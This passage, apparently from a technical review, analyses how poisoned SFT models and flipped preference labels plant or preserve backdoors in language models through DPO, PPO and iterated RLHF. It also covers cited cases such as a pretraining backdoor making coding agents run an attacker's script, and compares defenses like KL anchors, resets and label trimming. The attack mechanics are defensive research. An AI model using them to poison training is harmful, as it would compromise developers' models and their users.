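The exact solution offers an interpretation of these results, though the paper doesn't test it. For a triggered prompt, let $\ell_{\text{SFT}}$ be the SFT model's log-odds of giving a harmful answer rather than a refusal. Let $g$ be the reward gap by which clean feedback would favor the refusal, and $c$ the amount by which poisoned feedback shifts the gap toward the harmful answer. After one preference stage, the log-odds are

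$$\ell = \ell_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{c-g}{\beta}.$$

This is one step of the sum that describes a reference moving over many rounds. A poisoned SFT model raises the first term, so the attacker needs less corruption in the second term.

Suppose that on triggered prompts, the log-odds of a harmful answer are −7 for a clean SFT model and 2 for a poisoned one. Clean preference training subtracts 9 nats from each model's log-odds. The table shows the share of harmful answers after one stage.

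| Shift from poisoned preferences, $c/\beta$ | Clean SFT model | Poisoned SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.00001% | 0.09% |
| 12 nats | 1.8% | 99% |
| 18 nats | 88% | Nearly 100% |

In the first row, a test with 250 prompts would probably produce no harmful answers from either model, although their log-odds differ by 9 nats. The second row resembles the PPO results, where both attacks had to be present. The third resembles the DPO results, where preference poisoning alone produced most of the effect and SFT poisoning added the rest. The additive and complementary patterns could therefore come from the same sum, with a weaker preference attack in the PPO runs. The larger β in those runs would weaken the attack, since a given change in reward moves the log-odds a third as far at β = 0.3 as at β = 0.1. However, β is not the only difference, because the PPO runs also trained small adapter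 matrices instead of the whole model.

The sum also fits the three-stage results. Clean DPO takes the poisoned model's log-odds of a harmful answer from 2 to −7. If a poisoned PPO stage then adds a net 3 nats, the log-odds rise only to −4, and 1.8% of the answers are harmful. Applied directly to the poisoned SFT model, the same PPO stage would have made 99% of the answers harmful. These numbers were chosen to match the pattern, so they show that the explanation is possible but don't confirm it. Testing it would require measuring the probabilities of harmful answers and refusals after each stage.

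Sampling could explain the PPO results equally well, since PPO learns only from the policy's own responses. A clean SFT model almost never gives harmful answers, so a poisoned reward model has few to reward. A poisoned SFT model gives many when the trigger appears, but a clean DPO stage between SFT and PPO makes them rare again. DPO learns from responses in the dataset instead of sampling them, and poisoning only the preference data did work with DPO. If sampling is the explanation, the SFT model matters because training starts from it, and its role as the reference may be unimportant.

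### Why a poisoned reference did not preserve the backdoor

Clean DPO removed the backdoor even though the reference policy still had it, but this is weak evidence that a poisoned reference has little effect on the policy. The DPO loss uses the reference's probabilities only for prompts in the preference data. The clean data contained no triggered prompts, so the reference's behavior on them never entered the loss. On the prompts that did appear, the poisoned SFT model behaved almost normally. Clean PPO also leaves out the reference's behavior on triggered prompts, because it applies the KL penalty only to prompts used in training.

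The exact solution would leave the backdoor in place here, because without feedback on triggered prompts, the optimal policy matches the poisoned reference on them. The real models must have generalized from harmful requests without the trigger to the same kind of request with it. This would be easier when the trigger is an ordinary sentence than when it is a string of characters that changes the prompt more, but the researchers tested only ordinary phrases.

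Even if the clean data had included triggered prompts with correct labels, the KL penalty toward a poisoned reference would probably have done little to prevent correction at $\beta = 0.1$. Finding no harmful answers in 250 prompts suggests a true rate below about 1.2%. Reducing the rate from 90% to that level means lowering the log-odds by 6.6 nats, which requires a reward gap of 0.66 between refusals and harmful answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, refusals would need to win about 66% of their comparisons with harmful answers. With $\beta = 0.3$ they would need to win 88%. Raising the KL coefficient to limit drift from a clean reference under poisoned labels therefore also makes it harder for clean labels to correct a policy whose reference is poisoned.

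### Clean training that leaves a backdoor in place

In other experiments, clean preference training had almost no effect on a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for command-line agents. If a request included a file path with a certain company name in it, the agent would run a command that downloaded and executed the attacker's script. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after clean SFT and 91.3% after clean DPO, which used the SFT model as its reference and $\beta = 0.2$. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The success rate per attempt also barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.3%.

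The preference data probably explain much of the difference. Sanderson and colleagues' clean comparisons concerned harmful requests, so they trained the model directly against the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used 9,369 comparisons about conversational safety, which did little to discourage the agent from running a particular command. They also did much less DPO training, with about 220 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. Sanderson and colleagues used five times that rate and, if they trained on the whole dataset, about 2,700 updates.

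*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) compared several attacks under the same clean SFT and DPO. Backdoors that produced gibberish or revealed the prompt persisted, as did false beliefs and product preferences that needed no trigger. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably reduce safety after training. This fits the idea that clean feedback removes behavior it penalizes, but the trigger still changed the responses, often making them incoherent. The researchers suspect their models were too weak to learn the harmful behavior properly.

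A backdoor in the starting weights can also survive training that uses no reference policy. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), benign SFT, which has no KL penalty, reduced a 7-billion-parameter coding agent's attack success rate from 100% to 20%. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left it at 20%. When the attacker refined the backdoored weights before handing over the model, the attack success rate was still 74% after the same SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning. The unrefined backdoor's initial 100% success rate therefore did not show how easily training would erode it. Zhan and colleagues link survival to how strongly the trigger is associated with the behavior, and to how little the gradients of benign training conflict with that association.

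Sanderson and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards because it has no preference labels to poison. But inherited backdoors are still a problem for agents trained this way. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model still had a 92.7% success rate after this training.

### Separating the starting point from the reference

Sanderson and colleagues used one model as both starting point and reference, as Wolf and colleagues did in their iterated runs. This is common practice, and *Rewriting or Reweighting? (2026)* notes that its DPO software uses a frozen copy of the initial policy as the reference unless the user specifies another model. Two papers have separated the two roles in experiments on ordinary performance, without poisoning. *sDPO (2024)* changed only the reference, keeping the starting model and preference data the same, and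 got better results with a reference that had already been through preference training than with the starting model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization (2024)* found that a stronger reference helped only when it was compatible with the model being trained.

To test for poisoning, one could train a clean and a poisoned SFT model, then run DPO with each of the four combinations of starting point and reference. All four runs would use the same preference data, which must include triggered prompts so that the reference's behavior on them affects the loss. If poisoned labels add a net 3 nats, these predictions follow from the earlier example.

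| Starting model | Reference | Harmful answers if training reaches the optimum | If the starting weights dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1.8% | Rare |
| Poisoned | Clean | 1.8% | Common |
| Clean | Poisoned | 99% | Rare |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 99% | Common |

In the second row, a poisoned model with a clean reference should lose most of its backdoor at the optimum, even while it trains on poisoned labels, because its log-odds would have to fall from 2 to −4. If the backdoor stayed strong after long training, the starting weights would probably be the cause. Repeating the runs with correct labels on the triggered prompts would show how strongly a poisoned reference resists clean feedback, and varying β would show whether that resistance grows as the formula predicts.

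The researchers would need to run each combination with several random seeds. Among Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, the success rate after DPO ranged from 29.6% to 85.4% across three seeds, although the seeds also affected pretraining. The researchers would also need to measure both log-odds and generated answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks (2026)*, models trained with DPO learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but produced such responses less often on new prompts.

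Even that experiment would cover only one hand-over. Sanderson and colleagues' longest pipeline has two hand-overs, but it uses different training methods at each stage and has no repeated rounds in which labelers judge fresh responses from the latest policy. To test a moving reference, researchers would need to continue the four combinations for several rounds.

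## Ways to cap total drift across rounds

With a moving reference, the log-odds of a response depend on the sum of the rewards from every round. A developer can limit the total drift by choosing a reference policy that gives old rewards less weight in that sum, or by reducing the influence of false comparisons on each round's reward.

### Reference choices in published methods

Wolf and colleagues trace iterated RLHF to a 2022 project at Anthropic by Yuntao Bai and others, who wanted to fix reward models that were unreliable for high-scoring responses. Bai's team restarted from the SFT model in every round. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, restarting this way led to the least overoptimization.

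Practice varies more in reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. According to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO originally penalized divergence from a reference such as the SFT model, while iterative versions can use the current policy. ProRL resets its reference periodically because, according to Huang and colleagues, the penalty toward a fixed reference could dominate the training loss and slow learning.

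Some methods move the reference without an explicit KL penalty. The algorithms behind the Kimi models train the log ratio of the new policy to the previous one to match the reward. Huang and colleagues show that this implicitly resets the reference, so a developer who looks only for a KL term in the code could miss it. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, drops the KL term.

A penalty can also use a very recent policy as its reference. *Target Policy Optimization* penalizes its GRPO baseline for moving away from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. In experiments with models trained from scratch, when rewards were rare, removing this penalty made the error rise during training. The penalty keeps training stable but does not limit total drift, because its reference moves with every batch.

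### Adding a penalty toward the original model

A developer can keep the moving reference and add a permanent penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for distance from the original model $\pi_0$. In round $t$, the policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_t] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The two penalties contain the same term, $\log\pi$, so we can collect it and solve as for a single penalty:

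$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}}\;\pi_0(y)^{\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t(y)}{\beta+\lambda}\right).$$

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* derives this update in different notation for training on conversations.

Let $s_t$ be the change since the original model in the log-odds of a harmful answer over a safe one, and let $m$ be the harmful answer's advantage in the fitted reward. The formula gives

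$$s_t = \frac{\beta s_{t-1} + m}{\beta+\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_T = \frac{m}{\lambda}\left[1-\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}\right)^{T}\right].$$

The total shift levels off at $m/\lambda$. In the one-in-a-million example, the net advantage is 0.4 and $\beta = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the first round adds 2.7 nats, and the total approaches 8. The harmful answer's odds therefore never exceed about 3 in 1,000, however long the attack lasts.

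This limit is the same as for a fixed reference with a KL coefficient of $\lambda$, and $\beta$ only changes how fast the policy approaches it. Using both penalties still helps because it averages the rewards over several rounds. With a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.05, one corrupted round would add all 8 nats at once instead of 2.7. If no further feedback arrives, the 2.7 nats shrink to 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8 over the next three rounds.

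The added penalty also limits drift from the clean run. If corruption moves each reward by at most $\Delta$ per round, it can change a response's probability by at most a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\Delta}{\lambda}\right),$$

for any number of rounds. With $\Delta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, this factor is 2.2. With only the moving reference, it was 55 after ten rounds and still growing.

The minimum $\lambda$ depends on how rare the harmful answer is at the start. Suppose rewards span one unit and the attacker controls every label on the harmful answer and the safe one, so the harmful answer's reward can exceed the safe answer's by as much as 1. Keeping the harmful answer less likely than the safe one then requires $\lambda$ above 0.072 if its initial odds are one in a million, and above 0.145 if they are one in 1,000. If the harmful answer is more likely than the safe one under the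 original model, no value of $\lambda$ is enough.

### Slow updates and periodic resets

Another option is to move the reference only part of the way toward the latest policy. Suppose its log-probabilities move by a fraction $a$ of the difference after each round. For log-linear policies, this is the same as averaging the weights, as Wolf and colleagues did in their interpolation runs. In each round, the optimal policy is $m/\beta$ beyond the reference in log-odds, so the reference then moves by $am/\beta$. After $T$ rounds, the policy has shifted by

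$$s_T = \frac{m}{\beta}\big[1+a(T-1)\big].$$

A small $a$ slows the growth but sets no upper limit. Replacing the reference less often has a similar effect. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the reference after a preset number of training steps. In theory, replacement should happen only once the policy has converged under the current penalty, but convergence is hard to detect in practice.

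The table compares these designs in the one-in-a-million example, where raising the harmful answer to even odds takes 13.8 nats. The last row uses a fixed reference but divides $\beta$ by the round number.

| Design | Shift after 4 rounds (nats) | Shift after 10 rounds (nats) | Upper limit (nats) | First round with better than even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, β = 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Never |
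| Reference replaced every round | 16 | 40 | None | 4 |
| Reference moves a tenth of the way | 5.2 | 7.6 | None | 26 |
| Reference replaced every five rounds | 4 | 8 | None | 16 |
| Replaced every round, plus λ = 0.05 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 8 | Never |
| Fixed reference, β divided by round number | 16 | 40 | None | 4 |

The last design shows that a fixed reference gives no lasting limit if the developer keeps weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this schedule against reference resets. The schedule was designed to give both methods the same optimal policy in every round, assuming earlier rounds had converged. It improved on a constant $\beta$, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model has worked well. If an attacker has corrupted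 the reward model, that region may be bad, and staying close to it would be a disadvantage.

When the reward changes between rounds, the two methods have different weaknesses. Resets add up the rewards from all rounds, so one corrupted round leaves a lasting shift. The schedule uses only the latest reward but multiplies it by the round number. If the first three rounds give no signal about a harmful answer and the attacker corrupts the fourth, resets add 4 nats, while the schedule adds 16 nats. An attacker would therefore prefer to wait for a later round if the developer used the schedule.

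### The cost to honest feedback

A limit on total drift restricts good changes as much as harmful ones. Suppose a better answer starts at odds of one in 1,000 and honest labels give it an advantage of 0.4. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, its share cannot exceed about 5%. Adding the penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$ to a moving reference lets its share approach 75%. With the moving reference alone, its share exceeds 99.9% after four rounds.

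The same cost appears in the bound that Huang and colleagues prove for resets. Their limit on the shortfall in average reward, $\beta\log C/T$, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The permanent penalty replaces it in the long run with

$$\lambda\log C.$$

If the original model needs ten samples on average to produce an optimal response ($C = 10$) and $\lambda = 0.05$, the policy may permanently fall short of the optimal reward by up to 0.12. The bound comes from comparing the limiting policy with one that samples only the original model's optimal responses.

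Resets also help restrain the policy during training, because they allow a strong penalty in each round. For log-linear policies trained by gradient steps, Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of any response stays within a factor of $\exp(8B/\beta)$ of the current reference throughout a round, where $B$ bounds the size of the reward. The exponent is four times the $2B/\beta$ that applies to the exact optimum, but this is one of the few caps that allow for imperfect training. At every reset, the cap starts again from the new reference.

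A developer could keep the permanent penalty but occasionally replace the original model as the reference, using only a policy that has passed an audit. In the example, the harmful answer could then gain at most 8 nats between audits. It could reach even odds after two such periods, but about 0.3% of the answers would already be harmful after the first. An audit of 1,000 relevant prompts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. The audit would probably miss a backdoor, because the auditors don't know the trigger. This proposal is inferred from the formulas and still needs experimental support.

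### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Choosing a different reference limits the effect of a corrupted reward but doesn't make the reward more accurate. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead limit the influence of each comparison on the learned reward. In each of $K$ episodes, a learner tries a sequence of actions, and a labeler compares it with one fixed alternative. An attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most $C$ labels in total. The attacker can use everything that happened earlier, so the theory covers adaptive attacks.

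The fixed alternative in this setup is a sequence of actions used for comparison. It is unrelated to a reference policy, and the objective has no KL penalty.

The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. A false label does the most damage when it concerns a combination of features that the learner has rarely seen. Ni and Lai measure this uncertainty before the label arrives. Let $z$ be the feature difference between the two sequences and $\Sigma$ the matrix of information from earlier comparisons. The uncertainty is $u = \sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$, and the comparison gets the weight

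$$w = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\chi}{u}\right),$$

where $\chi$ is a chosen threshold. Suppose $\chi = 0.1$ and $z$ has length 1. If $\Sigma$ contains one unit of information in that direction, the comparison has a weight of 0.1. At 25 units the weight is 0.5, and at 100 units the comparison counts in full.

Each false label can then add at most $\chi$ to the error in the estimated reward, measured relative to what the learner already knows, so together the $C$ false labels can add at most $\chi C$. The learner allows for this error by considering every reward consistent with the data and choosing the policy that looks best under the most favorable one. This makes it explore options it is still unsure about.

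Ni and Lai bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. They measure performance as the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. Corruption enters as a separate term. An additional false label adds a fixed amount to the bound, whenever it occurs, and its effect does not multiply over later episodes.

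The average regret per episode therefore goes to zero if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the number of episodes. An attacker who controls a constant share of the labels can prevent this. With 1,000 features, $\kappa = 0.2$, $\alpha = 1$ and 1% false labels, the corruption term is about 50 per episode, ignoring constants. If rewards can differ by at most 2, a bound this large guarantees nothing. The bound is useful when there are few false labels or few features.

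Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step decision problem with nine choices at the start, four possible outcomes and only two reward features. They flipped up to 20 of 6,000 labels using four attacks, called greedy, random, truth-aware and misleading-target. Their comparison method also allowed for corruption but gave every label full weight. When the learner was given the effects of its actions, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 with uncertainty weighting, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 without it. Weighting also helped when the learner had to learn those effects.

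A simpler learner that treated every label as honest sometimes had lower regret than either robust method. Its estimates had no allowance for corruption, so it did less unnecessary exploration. The robust method can therefore add more regret than the attack itself when there are few false labels. It also gives less weight to honest comparisons on unfamiliar topics, which would slow legitimate learning there. But once the attacker could flip 80 labels, the true reward fell outside the simpler learner's range of plausible values in all ten trials.

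### Collecting repeated labels

Ni and Lai also describe an earlier defense for online RLHF that collects several labels on the same sequence and assumes a limit on how many of those labels an attacker can corrupt. The defense appears to come from Chenye Yang and others (2025), whose work *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists as both an attack on online RLHF and a defense against it.

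Labeling the same comparison more times can limit the drift an attacker causes. Suppose honest labelers prefer the medicine warning 90% of the time and an attacker can flip five labels on that comparison. With 50 labels, the attacker can lower the warning's win rate to 80%, which shifts the reward gap by 0.81. With 500 labels, the attacker can lower it only to 89%, a shift of 0.11. At $\beta = 0.1$, the drift in one round falls from 8.1 nats to 1.1.

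The developer pays for ten times as many labels, so the same budget covers fewer prompts. The defense also depends on the attacker having a fixed number of false labels per comparison. A dishonest contractor who supplies 10% of the labels would supply 50 of the 500, so repetition would not reduce the contractor's influence.

### Removing influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a defense for one round of DPO. The defense relies on the fact that flipping a label in log-linear DPO shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, which the developer can calculate before training. The size of the shift is the same whichever response the label favors, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot hide an influential comparison.

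The method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient most, where $K$ is now an upper limit on the number of false labels. It does not identify which labels are false. A softer version keeps these comparisons but reduces their weight, giving the least weight to the most influential ones. Both methods keep DPO's reference policy and KL coefficient.

The paper proves that the trained policy stays within a fixed distance of the policy that ordinary DPO would have produced from clean labels. The bound on the KL divergence between them is

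$$\frac12\left(\frac{\Delta_G}{\mu_G}\right)^2.$$

Here $\Delta_G$ combines the error from discarding honest data with the largest possible effect of any remaining false labels. The curvature $\mu_G$ is small when the remaining data constrain some direction only weakly. The bound holds at every training step if the parameters stay in a limited region around the reference.

This guarantee directly limits the drift caused by poisoning, but it is loose for realistic amounts of corruption. In the paper's main experiment, the policy had 384 features and $\beta = 1$. If training can move all 384 and the limit on false labels is 1% of the data, the explicit version of the bound is at least about 265 nats, even when the data cover all directions evenly. To get the bound below 1 nat, the limit would have to be fewer than about 100 false labels among the experiment's 160,000 comparisons.

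The measured drift was much smaller. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels and calculated the KL divergence from the clean-trained policy over sets of 100 candidate responses.

| Attack | Method | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential labels flipped | DPO | 0.155 |
| Most influential labels flipped | Soft trimming | 0.064 |
| Most influential labels flipped | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Labels chosen to reach a target policy | DPO with quadratic penalty | 0.130 |
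| Labels chosen to reach a target policy | Soft trimming with quadratic penalty | 0.123 |
| Labels chosen to reach a target policy | Trim-K with quadratic penalty | 0.118 |

The first attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, since the defense removes exactly the labels that the attacker flipped. Against the targeted attack, adding trimming to the quadratic penalty reduced drift by only 9%. The penalty pulls the policy's parameters toward the reference, and this may have provided most of the protection in those runs. The paper also reports that when fewer labels were false, the harm from discarding data and adding the penalty could outweigh the benefit.

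Repeating Trim-K in every round would not by itself bound the total drift. Small errors that survive trimming still add up if they point in the same direction and the reference moves between rounds. The developer would also discard influential honest comparisons every time.

### Randomizing labels with a fixed reference

In their work on private RLHF, Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for online training with a fixed reference. At each step, the algorithm fits a reward to all the labels so far, then computes a new policy from the same reference. A separate policy explores by adding a bonus of up to 1 to the reward of uncertain responses. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the log-probability of any response can differ from the reference by at most $(B+1)/\beta$, even if an attacker controls every label. This cap follows from the exact solution and does not grow with the number of steps.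 But with $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is 20 nats, which is enough for a one-in-a-million response to become dominant.

To protect privacy, each label goes through a randomizer that keeps it with probability $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$ and reverses it otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the label is correct only 52.5% of the time. The regret, which here includes the KL penalty, grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, multiplied by

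$$\left(\frac{e^\epsilon+1}{e^\epsilon-1}\right)^2.$$

The proof assumes that labels are reversed at random and that the learner knows the probability of reversal, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse.

Randomizing the labels still limits the effect of poisoning over many rounds. Replacing one label before it enters the randomizer changes the probability of any later outcome by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, so $k$ false labels change it by at most a factor of $e^{k\epsilon}$. This bound covers everything computed from the randomized labels, including published weights and policies trained with a moving reference. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, ten false labels could make a harmful outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely over the whole run.

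This protection greatly limits legitimate improvement. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, matching the accuracy of clean labels takes about 400 times as many comparisons. Wu and colleagues tested an offline version with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Its win rate was 53.0% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, no better than the SFT model's 53.8%. At $\epsilon = 2$ it reached 60.7%, still below ordinary DPO's 70.4%, and ten false labels could then make an outcome 485 million times as likely. Wu and colleagues did not run the online algorithm, which requires too much computation to be practical.

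A dishonest labeler may also be able to bypass the randomizer. In Wu and colleagues' privacy model, randomization happens before the developer sees the label, for instance on the labeler's own device. The learner corrects for the expected reversals by scaling up the remaining signal. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a false label that bypassed the randomizer would therefore count about 20 times as much as an honest one. To protect against poisoning, the developer would have to control the randomizer, so labelers would have to trust the developer with their original labels.

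### Combining an anchor with honest data

The choice of reference matters even when honest feedback steadily reduces the effect of false comparisons. Suppose a corrupted batch shifts a reward gap by 0.1 in the first round. Each later round adds an equally large batch of honest comparisons to the pooled data, so the shift falls to roughly 0.05, then 0.033, and so on. With $\beta = 0.1$, the drift from the clean run is as follows.

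| Reference | After 1 round (nats) | After 10 rounds (nats) | After 100 rounds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Moving | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Moving, plus λ = 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 | About 0.02 |

With only a moving reference, drift keeps growing even as the reward becomes more accurate each round, because the policy keeps its earlier shifts. Adding a penalty toward the original model makes those shifts fade, so later honest data can reduce the drift as well as the reward error.
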